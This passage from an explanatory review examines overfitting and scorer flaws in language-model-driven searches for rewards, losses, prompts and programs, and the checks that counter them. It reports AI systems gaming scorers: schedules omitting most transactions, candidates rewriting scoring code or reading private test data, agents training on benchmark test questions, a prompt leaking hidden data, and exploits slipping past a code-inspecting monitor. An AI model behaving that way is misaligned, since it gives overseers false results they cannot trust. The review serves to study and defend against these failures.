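| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

The numbers are Elo ratings. "New areas" are four research fields, including multi-agent reinforcement learning and traffic prediction, that the researchers excluded from the tuning.

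Meta-test ratings rose with the number of tasks used to tune the prompt, in both familiar and new areas. The prompt tuned on 30 tasks should beat the one-task prompt in 64% of meta-test comparisons in familiar areas and 56% in new ones. Meta-train ratings did not follow this pattern. In familiar areas, choosing the prompt with the highest meta-train rating would have meant using the five-task prompt, which was second worst on the meta-test.

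The overfitting is visible in the text of the one-task prompt, which sets target scores for Breakout and Freeway and even specifies how much the Breakout scores should vary between runs. The prompt also gives the best score so far on Asterix, one of the games that were supposed to be hidden from the agent, although Claude had instructions not to reveal the meta-test data. The agent's search kept the two sets of tasks separate, but information leaked through the loop around it. DiscoBench uses the same four games, split in the same way, for two of its areas. This overlap should have helped the one-task prompt in those areas, but the prompt still had the lowest meta-test rating overall.

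Using more varied tasks reduced the overfitting but did not remove it. The 30-task prompt gives more general advice, such as normalising inputs and preferring stable results. But it also has a section whose heading gives special focus to reinforcement learning as the "current task", probably left over from a recent task.

Each number of tasks had only one final prompt, so a lucky or unlucky series of revisions could have changed the order. The confidence intervals around the ratings don't account for this, because they describe uncertainty about how good each prompt is, not how good another prompt tuned the same way would be. In the new areas, the intervals for the best and worst prompts also overlap (995 to 1052 and 954 to 1011). The trend is plausible and fits the theory, but four prompts are weak evidence for it.

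### POISE was selected on the benchmarks it reports

In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for better ways to train language models to solve mathematics problems. Their system, POISE, starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers each question several times (eight here), and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Gemini 3 Pro proposed changes to this algorithm, wrote the code and analysed the results. POISE used each candidate algorithm to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems.

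The search evaluated 64 algorithms, including GRPO. The selection score, Overall, is a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO scored 47.8, and the best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5. VM-AV-GRPO changes how rare correct answers are scaled and compared during training.

All six benchmarks in the paper's results table are part of the score that guided the search, so none of them is a held-out test of the algorithm. The table's "held-out" label is true only of the trained model, which didn't train on the benchmark questions. The gain of 4.6 points is the winning algorithm's selection score.

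The gain looks less secure when split by benchmark. On the first three benchmarks below, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right, and the last three allow one attempt. The last column averages the changes for the seven variants that Xia and colleagues highlight as strong or representative.

| Benchmark | GRPO (%) | Best variant (%) | Average change, seven variants |
|---|---|---|---|
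| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 43.3 | +10.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 | +2.4 |
| AMC | 84.3 | 88.0 | +0.3 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.6 | −0.5 |
| Minerva | 24.6 | 24.3 | −0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 35.3 | −0.6 |

AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. The best variant solved 13 and GRPO solved 8, and those five extra problems account for about 3.3 of the 4.6 points. On the three larger benchmarks, where a few lucky answers matter less, the seven variants were slightly worse than GRPO on average.

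Chance could produce a gain of this size. The best of 64 equally good algorithms would score about 2.3 standard deviations above their average, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 points in Overall would be enough. Each AIME problem is worth two-thirds of a point. If the number solved typically varied by two on each of the two AIME sets, that alone would give a standard deviation of 1.9 points. These scores don't show how large the noise is, and the variants weren't equally good.

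A more favourable explanation is that the new algorithms may help a model try more varied solutions, which would raise the chance that one of 32 attempts is right without improving its single best answer. But scores on the other two benchmarks with 32 attempts rose much less than on AIME 2025. All seven variants beat GRPO on AIME 2025, including some that did no better on AIME 2024. An unlucky GRPO run on the 30 AIME 2025 problems would produce this pattern. Training GRPO and the winning algorithm several more times, and testing them on a later year's competition, would show which explanation is right.

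### New update rules on five new environments

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) reduced the noise much more. It extended REvolve, the system for evolving driving rewards, to evolve complete *update rules*, the code that turns an agent's experience into changes in its policy. It banned several standard techniques, including learning from estimates of future reward, to encourage unfamiliar ideas.

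The researchers trained each candidate five times in each of five environments, so its selection score summarises 25 training runs. They ran four searches, each for ten generations with at least 24 new candidates per generation. Two used GPT-5.2 and two used Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude's best rules scored much lower than GPT-5.2's, so the researchers kept only the best rule from each GPT-5.2 search.

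Both winners learn a model of the environment and use it to predict a few steps ahead. CG-FPD plans with this model and trains the policy to copy the plans. DF-CWP-CP adjusts the policy directly so that it does well in short sequences that the model predicts. The table compares both algorithms with PPO and with the best of four standard algorithms, including PPO. Higher scores are better, and the search used only the first five environments.

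| Environment | PPO | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 247 | 250 | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | −128 | −128 | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | −63.5 | −61.9 | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher (new) | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer (new) | 95 | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum (new) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
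| Walker2d (new) | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher (new) | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

CG-FPD beat PPO in two of the five environments used in the search, tied in one and lost in two, and it had the same record in the new environments. DF-CWP-CP had three wins, a tie and a loss against PPO in the search environments, but one win, a tie and three losses in the new ones.

Four of the five environments used in the search have a few discrete actions, such as pushing left or right, while all five new environments require continuous forces. This difference makes the transfer test demanding and could explain part of DF-CWP-CP's decline. It also makes CG-FPD's results on Reacher and Swimmer more impressive.

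But the test was not completely held out. After the search, the researchers tuned the numerical settings inside each winning rule and reported the best tuned performance in each environment. Their description suggests that they tuned the settings on the new environments too. If so, only the code was new to those environments, and the results show how well the rules can be adapted to a new problem. The rules might do worse if used unchanged.

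Two details in the paper also need checking. The paper reports exactly the same average and standard deviation on Pusher for PPO and another standard algorithm, SAC, which could be a copying error. The appendix lists Hopper as one of the ten environments, but the results include Pusher instead. This may be a harmless mistake, but replacing a test after seeing its result would make the remaining tests less independent.

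The scores also come from the best version of the policy in each training run. Sygkounas and colleagues retested those versions on 100 new episodes, which removes most of the effect of luck in picking them. But their training curves show that policies trained with either rule often got worse later in training, so anyone using these rules would need to keep testing the policy and save the best version.

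### Searching far from the target

A search can even use tasks of an entirely different kind from those its designers care about. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* searched for a preference loss using tasks with simulated bodies, which take much less compute than training chat models. Its candidates all belong to a family of losses called Mirror Preference Optimization, in which a set of numbers determines the shape of the loss. No language model wrote them. The paper tuned the numbers with evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to them and moves towards the changes that score well.

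Keeping the search away from the chat benchmark makes the reported gain more accurate but can produce a worse loss function. In the earlier example of 100 candidates with one run each, selection scores had a correlation of about 0.46 with true value, and the winner was truly better than average by 0.034. If scores on simulated bodies had a correlation of only 0.2 with true value on language models, the winner of that search would be better than average by 0.015. Searching on simulated bodies would find a better loss function than searching on the chat benchmark only if the correlation were above 0.46.

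If the search has overfitted to the simulated bodies, the gain will be small or absent when researchers train a language model. They will see this if they test a single loss chosen beforehand. If they try several on the chat benchmark and keep the best, they are selecting on that benchmark again, though from a much shorter list.

Restricting the family of losses rules out some accidents of free-form code, such as the forgotten $\beta$ in the losses from Lu and colleagues' search, but it doesn't guarantee protection against overfitting either. Selection works better only if the restriction reduces the differences between candidates in scorer-specific gain more than their differences in true value. Booth and colleagues ranked rewards made up of only four numbers each, and changing one setting of the learner still almost completely reordered them.

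### How much of each gain carried over

The table lists the tests that guided each search and those that didn't. The measures differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The first row uses the average of the seven best losses from the DiscoPOP search.

| Search | Tests used for selection | Tests not used to select the code or prompt | Result on selection tests | Result on the other tests |
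|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP, seven best losses | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.047 out of 10 above the study's DPO model | 0.5 points above that model, 1.4 below the public DPO model |
| DiscoBench, DeepSeek agent | meta-train tasks | meta-test tasks | 46% chance of beating the baseline | 29% |
| Prompt tuned on 30 tasks | sampled DiscoGen tasks | DiscoBench | tasks changed during tuning, so no single score | 64% chance of beating the one-task prompt in familiar areas, 56% in new ones |
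| POISE | six mathematics benchmarks | none of the six | 4.6 points above GRPO | no comparison on these benchmarks |
| CG-FPD | five environments | five others, probably used to tune its settings | beat PPO in 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| DF-CWP-CP | five environments | five others, probably used to tune its settings | beat PPO in 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

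## What happens when a longer search finds a flaw in the scoring program?

A scoring program can also go wrong because of a mistake in its code. The best evidence comes from searches in which a language model writes other kinds of programs, such as schedulers, so it applies to rewards and losses only by analogy. These searches use the same outer loop, but the scoring program runs each candidate directly, with no training step, so researchers can run much longer searches than in reward design.

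The analogy is also limited because a scheduler involves no training step. Its output is scored directly, so it can exploit a mistake in the scoring program directly. A reward or loss affects the score only through the policy or model it trains, so training would have to produce the behaviour that exploits the mistake, which probably makes such exploits rarer.

### One transaction out of a hundred

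Oved and colleagues compared three search strategies in *Evolution or Illusion?*, using GPT-5 mini to write the programs for all three. OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations of programs, EvoX also revises its own rule for choosing which programs to build on, and AdaEvolve shifts effort between populations during the search.

Three of the five tasks were practical: serving requests to language models (PRISM), broadcasting data cheaply (Cloudcast), and ordering database transactions so that they finish sooner. The other two were geometry problems: packing circles into a square and spreading points out in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem). For each strategy and task, Oved and colleagues ran 40 independent searches, called *seeds*, of 200 iterations each. Studies in this field usually run one seed and sometimes up to three.

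The table shows the expected best score with one seed and with forty. Higher is better.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 2.614 → 2.636 | 2.547 → 2.623 | 2.614 → 2.636 |
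| Heilbronn (hundredths) | 2.96 → 3.52 | 2.93 → 3.39 | 3.04 → 3.50 |

AdaEvolve led on four of the five tasks with one seed, but EvoX led on three with forty seeds, although its lead in circle packing was tiny. The best way to divide a budget between seeds and iterations also varied by method. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each.

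AdaEvolve scored 21,277 on transaction scheduling, about four times the best earlier result, because of a flaw in the scorer. The score is $10^6/(1+\text{makespan})$, where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. A validity check rejects schedules that repeat a transaction but doesn't test whether all 100 transactions in a workload are there. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each of three workloads and left out the other 297. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45. EvoX, whose best program was the only one of the three to schedule all 300 transactions, scored lowest.

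Two of AdaEvolve's forty seeds found the one-transaction schedule. A study using one of those seeds, picked at random, would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, rising to 15% with three seeds and 44% with ten. Once a search finds such a program, the program ranks first, as in the earlier example of a rare candidate that exploits the scorer.

The flaw also distorts the one-seed column, which is an average over all forty seeds. If the two seeds that exploited the flaw each scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900. That average would put AdaEvolve last on this task instead of first.

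In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-ran winning programs from 600 searches with the same set-up and found another flaw, this time in Cloudcast. The scorer took transfer prices from the candidate's own plan, so a program could understate its costs, and EvoX's best Cloudcast program did this. Without that program, EvoX's lead over a simple baseline fell from 8% to 5%, the same as AdaEvolve's, so EvoX's rise from last to first on Cloudcast is probably due in large part to the flaw. Heilbronn gives cleaner evidence that rankings change with the number of seeds, because its scorer checks outputs properly, but EvoX's lead there is under 1%.

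Feedback helps an exploit spread once a search has found it. In the worst transaction-scheduling seed, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates scored at that exploit's level.

### How much does feedback add?

The baseline in the token study was *independent sampling*, in which the language model writes each program from the task description without seeing earlier programs or scores. If a search with feedback doesn't beat this baseline, the feedback isn't responsible for its gains.

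Researchers usually compare revising programs with sampling them independently by letting each method generate the same number of programs. But a revision prompt contains the program being revised and several others, so each revision used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,100 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Oved and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same number of tokens, which allowed about six times as many independent samples as revisions.

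At equal cost, and with exploits removed, evolutionary search beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all on Heilbronn, evolutionary search led by 23% to 28%.

Removing the exploits changed the results more than accounting for tokens did. It lowered AdaEvolve's score in transaction scheduling from 5.06 times the baseline to 1.02 times. The published ratios imply that keeping the exploits would have raised the average over all 15 combinations from 1.07 to about 1.35, whereas switching from equal programs to equal tokens lowered it only from 1.09 to 1.07. In transaction scheduling, the largest effect of feedback was to help the search find and spread a flaw. The independent samples apparently included no one-transaction schedule, since their best score was about a fifth of AdaEvolve's.

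These results may understate what feedback can do. Oved and colleagues had only 8,000 independent samples per task, so they had to stop the comparison after about a fifth of the evolutionary searches' proposals. By then sampling had nearly levelled off, while the evolutionary searches were still improving. The language model also matters. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the two geometry tasks gave similar results, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolutionary search led by an average of 30% on the three practical tasks.

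Counting tokens matters less for rewards and losses, because training uses nearly all the compute. A fair baseline needs the same number of training runs, with new rewards or losses written without feedback. Eureka came close to this when it compared two rounds of 16 rewards with one round of 32, and feedback helped on average. The scheduling results don't contradict that finding, but they show that researchers need to check the best candidates found with and without feedback before they credit the feedback.

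### Mistakes that a patch can fix

In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) present a system in which a coding agent directs the whole search. While adapting scoring programs from earlier work, they found several that gave high scores to programs that hadn't done the task.

Some scorers didn't check the output properly. In one task, a program had to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it more cheaply, but the scorer didn't check that the original data were still there. A meaningless table scored 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best table that kept the original data.

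Other scorers ran the candidate in the same process that computed its score, so the candidate could alter the scoring functions or report a score of its own. Generated rewards and losses are also code that runs inside the training program, so a fitness function or benchmark that isn't kept separate from them could have the same weakness.

A third problem was leaked test data. One task tests how well programs balance an unseen workload, and the agent found two ways to learn about the workload in advance. One raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201. Blocking suspicious keywords in the code didn't stop the other.

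Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed these flaws by checking outputs against the original task data, running candidates separately from the scorer, and blocking candidates' access to private data and printed messages. They report that valid solutions keep their scores. This is usually true when a coding flaw is fixed, because the patch only enforces a rule that was already part of the task.

A patch removes only flaws that someone has noticed. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also used transaction scheduling and Cloudcast but list no flaws in either, though they didn't attempt a complete audit and their versions of the code may have differed. They call a score of about 26.26 the known optimum on PRISM, yet AdaEvolve reached 26.79 in the study by Oved and colleagues. Either the optimum is higher than Farahbakhsh and colleagues thought, or the program that scored 26.79 needs closer inspection.

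Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve has run into similar problems in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes searches that exploited approximate checks. For example, a quantity had to be positive everywhere, but the scorer tested only a finite set of points. Testing more closely spaced points makes that exploit harder, but only a proof would rule it out.

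### Correct code with a narrow metric

A scorer can also compute exactly what its designers specified and still rank the wrong program highest. In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) searched for algorithms that reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from its later distribution. Cosmologists use such reconstructions to measure a pattern left by early sound waves. This pattern shows up mainly at large scales.

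The first metric averaged the correlation between the reconstruction and the true distribution equally over all scales. The search found algorithms that traded a lot of accuracy at large scales for slightly more at small scales. These algorithms scored well but were useless for the intended measurement.

For example, suppose the metric averages correlation over 50 bands, 10 of which cover large scales. An algorithm that loses 0.19 of correlation in each of those 10 bands lowers its average by 0.038. If it also gains 0.05 in each of the other 40, it raises its average by 0.040, so it scores higher than an algorithm that left the large scales alone.

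Li and colleagues added a penalty for low correlation at large scales, and report that this stopped the problem. The original program computed the average correctly, so instead of fixing a bug, they had to decide which scales mattered and replace the metric with one that reflected that decision. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which reports a mathematical search with AlphaEvolve, states that the most time-consuming part of the project was revising the set-up until it matched the intended goal.

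Even the corrected metric in the cosmology search measures only part of what one might want. Li and colleagues scored candidates on one simulation and tested the winners on nine others, where the gains held up. The search started from the best human algorithm they knew of and raised the average correlation from 0.933 to 0.959. But on the same nine simulations, the correlation measured directly in space, instead of scale by scale, fell from 0.660 to 0.639. On a finer grid, the new algorithm also did worse than the human one at small scales. These losses may not matter for the intended measurement, but testing on new simulations with the same metric wouldn't have revealed them.

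One task used by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, recovering a clean signal from noise, had both a coding flaw and a narrow metric. The original scorer didn't check the output's length, so a program that returned only two data points scored 0.926. Enforcing the right length fixed that. But the metric also rewards smoothness, and the true signal oscillates, so the exact right answer scores only 0.727. After the correction, all five search systems in the comparison scored higher than that, from 0.729 to 0.795. The scorer is therefore misspecified in the same way as the walking reward that gives high scores to backwards hopping. Farahbakhsh and colleagues left the metric unchanged to keep their scores comparable with earlier work.

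### Do more capable models make these problems worse?

More capable models could find more coding flaws, but patching a flaw stops all of them from using it. A narrow metric may be a more lasting problem, because a more capable model can keep raising the score after the true value has started to fall. The evidence is indirect and mixed.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in one version of the benchmark. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

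Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests of those features in combination. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", although some of it may reflect weaker models failing to make the parts work together. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. The gap was widest on the largest programs, which are far longer than a typical reward or loss.

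The two results are compatible because an honest program can pass every test in *SpecBench* but not in *ImpossibleBench*. A more capable model is more likely to write an honest program that passes *SpecBench*, while in *ImpossibleBench* extra skill can raise the score only through cheating. By this reasoning, more capable proposers would do the most harm where the right behaviour doesn't get the highest score, as in the signal task. The strongest search system in that comparison moved furthest past the true signal's score. But all five systems used the same language model, so the comparison shows the effect of better search on one task and doesn't test the effect of a better model.

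*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on prediction tasks with a shortcut in the data. In one task, records from the same user or device appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up typical values instead of learning to predict them. Looking up values raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new users or devices. Across seven agents and three tasks, judge models classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%), but more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments, and its rate among the rest was 46.8%. Warning the agents against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

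These percentages measure different behaviour in different settings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling them into one rate and doesn't infer a general effect of model size from them. None of these studies varied the model that writes rewards or losses while keeping the scorer fixed, which a direct answer would require.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) is the closest case to a search for training losses. In it, agents fine-tune a language model to do well on a given benchmark. Some agents trained the model on the benchmark's test questions, and others submitted a model that somebody else had fine-tuned. A search that lets a language model write only the loss function, like the one by Lu and colleagues, prevents both, but it doesn't protect against a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

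## Which checks reduce the overfitting, and what do they cost?

Retraining, new tests and human inspection each catch a different kind of error, so none can replace the others.

| Check | Error it can catch | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain finalists on new seeds | score noise | one training run per repeat | anything that repeats on the same scorer |
| New tasks, learners or simulators | scorer-specific gain | training runs, plus building the test | flaws that the old and new tests share |
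| A judge model with unrelated errors | gain from pleasing the first judge | grading only | biases common to both judges |
| People watching the behaviour | misspecified scorer | people's time | rare faults, and things a video doesn't show |

Retraining works because each run draws new noise. It should cover several finalists, because a team that retrains only the winner will learn how inflated the winner's score was but not whether the runner-up is better.

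A new test should change the gain that is specific to the original scorer but not the candidate's true value. Changing the learner, the task and the simulator separately takes more runs than changing them together, but shows which one the candidate depended on. Adding a second judge takes much less compute because it can grade existing answers. Those answers should come from the retrained finalists, so that luck in the original runs doesn't count again. Even without a second judge, controlling for answer length can remove the known bias toward longer answers.

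People can notice faults that the scorer ignores, such as backwards hopping. They should watch randomly chosen clips, with measurements such as contact force shown beside the video. Even so, a fault that appears in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of ten clips.

A test also stops being held out once its results influence a choice. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) describes a search that shows a language model its failures on one set of questions and returns the program that does best on a second set. This reduces overfitting to the first set, but measuring how good the winner is would require a third set. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, two of the four search systems it examined overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. It recommends scoring winners again on private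 tests.

### Telling the search less

Two methods from 2015 let people reuse a test many times by limiting what they learn from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced the *reusable holdout*. An analyst can study a training set freely but can query a second set, the holdout, only through a program called Thresholdout. It works as follows:

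1. The analyst proposes something to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout computes its average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, Thresholdout returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
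5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues compared Thresholdout with an ordinary holdout on random data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 points, with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%. The ordinary holdout estimate was over 63%, while Thresholdout's estimate stayed close to 50%. When 20 attributes carried information about the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

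The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed for contest leaderboards, is simpler:

1. A contestant submits predictions, and the Ladder scores them on the holdout.
2. If the score beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. The margin is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items.

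Both methods reduce overfitting by limiting feedback, which gives the search fewer ways to adapt. Suppose a search receives only a yes or no for each of 100 candidates, and the answers stop after five yeses. If the feedback alone determines what the search proposes next, it could propose at most about 1.3 billion different candidates across all possible sequences of answers. With 10,000 test items, Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees with 95% confidence that every score is within 0.035 of its true value on a scale from 0 to 1. If the search instead received every score to three decimal places, the same argument would guarantee only that scores are within 0.19 of their true values.

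Blum and Hardt also attacked an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder, each using 4,000 labels, by submitting random guesses and combining the ones that scored well. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected by chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants.

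Neither method is well suited to a search with around a hundred candidates that each take a lot of compute. With 80 questions, the yes-or-no guarantee above only bounds the error to within 0.39, or about 3.5 points on MT-Bench's scale. For 100 queries, an error of at most 0.1 and a budget of one, the constants in Thresholdout's theorem require about 1.4 million holdout items, compared with about 415 for 100 candidates chosen in advance. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, but their own successful experiment still used 10,000 items.

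The Ladder would also have given GPT-4 very little feedback. If the difference between two chat models' grades on the same MT-Bench question has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the Ladder's margin is about 0.17. None of the losses that Lu and colleagues found beat their DPO model by more than 0.09, so the Ladder would have reported DPO's score every time, which would have been a fair summary of the evidence.

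Both methods also address only the chance error from which items are in the test, and reward searches have little of that error. They are limited more by the number of different physics settings or tasks, and a team might have only five or ten. The Ladder's margin also doesn't account for luck in training. Parallel searches weaken the Ladder further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

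As a rule of thumb, a search can still follow the Ladder and replace its current best candidate only when a new one beats it by more than the noise in the scores, including noise from training. For the final test, it is simpler to hold out some tasks until the search is over, or to create them only then, as DiscoGen does.

### A second agent that reads the code

Inspecting the code of candidate programs can catch those that exploit the scorer. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) adds this check to a program search called Vesper. After a candidate is scored, a second agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. The search can't build on candidates that this agent flags as exploits.

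The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where the best known sums of the radii are about 2.636. The smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, did all the inspecting. Each row summarises two runs with the same number of tokens. The last column excludes impossible scores above 3, which the researchers removed after the search.

| Model writing the programs | Could query earlier attempts | Share flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without inspection |
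|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without inspection, searches with the stronger model recorded scores above $10^{10}$, so some programs had clearly exploited the scorer. Inspection kept such scores out of the results. Ishibashi and colleagues also write that inspection improved the results with the stronger model, but the table doesn't support this. Compared with simply discarding scores above 3, inspection tied in one search and did slightly worse in the other. Inspection also used tokens that could have gone to generating more candidates, and searches with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

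The paper doesn't report how many flags were correct or, more importantly, how many exploits the inspector missed. Suppose 8% of candidates exploit the scorer and the inspector catches 90% of them. A search with 100 candidates then has a 55% chance of letting at least one exploit through, and if exploits score highest, the search will select one. The inspector thus becomes part of the scorer, and the search selects for exploits that the inspector misses. Telling the language model why a candidate failed would probably make this worse, because the model could revise the code until it passed.

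Reading the code for a reward or loss also misses problems that appear only after training. An inspector might notice Eureka's mislabelled speed penalty, but a sensible-looking reward can still train a strange gait, so the inspector would need to see the behaviour as well.

Strict rules in the scoring program require fewer resources where they apply. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) recommends checking the shape and number of a program's outputs and rejecting edits outside the permitted part of the code. At iteration 1,264, its own search changed scoring code that was supposed to be locked. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) also advises limiting what the language model can edit, after one generated program exceeded a memory limit, caught the error that should have stopped it, and kept running.

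### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

Researchers can also check a reward before training anything with it. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, starts with recordings of an agent's behaviour, called trajectories. A person says which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs. The reward function orders the same pairs by the total reward each trajectory earns, with later rewards discounted. The coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

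$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the reward and the person, and $Q$ is the number ordered in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only by the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A driving style that crashes on 10% of trips and completes the rest safely earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ points on average, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, though most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and a person with that preference agrees with the reward's ranking on five of them, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

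This check can catch flaws that don't show up with a particular learner. Under the bad bonus in the earlier corridor example, a robot that delays docking gets more reward than one that docks at once. A person would rank those two trajectories in the opposite order, so the check would expose the problem before anyone trained a robot.

The coefficient covers only the kinds of behaviour in the recordings, so the recordings need to be varied. It also doesn't measure whether a learner can make progress with the reward, so a reward of one point per successful hold would pass the check. Researchers could apply the same check to a fitness function, where it would directly test whether the scorer is misspecified.

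In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the rankings was added. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task metric, the same metric that determined which policies were better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but it does not show that people usually rank correctly.

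A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, and chose the better clip in each. Eleven other practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward. Policies trained on the rewards from the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

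Muslimani and colleagues also train rewards directly to raise a smooth version of the coefficient. Once a search uses a set of pairs to raise the coefficient, the coefficient on those pairs is a selection score, and checking the result requires new judgements on new trajectories.

### Treating a reward as evidence

A reward can be right everywhere its designer tested it and wrong in a new place. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address this by having the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. In their model, a designer who wants $w^*$ is more likely to write a reward $\tilde{w}$ if it produces behaviour that $w^*$ values in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

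$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

The feature vector $\phi(\xi)$ describes the path $\xi$ that the robot takes when it follows $\tilde{w}$, for example by how much grass and dirt the path crosses. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written reward to the rewards the designer might have meant.

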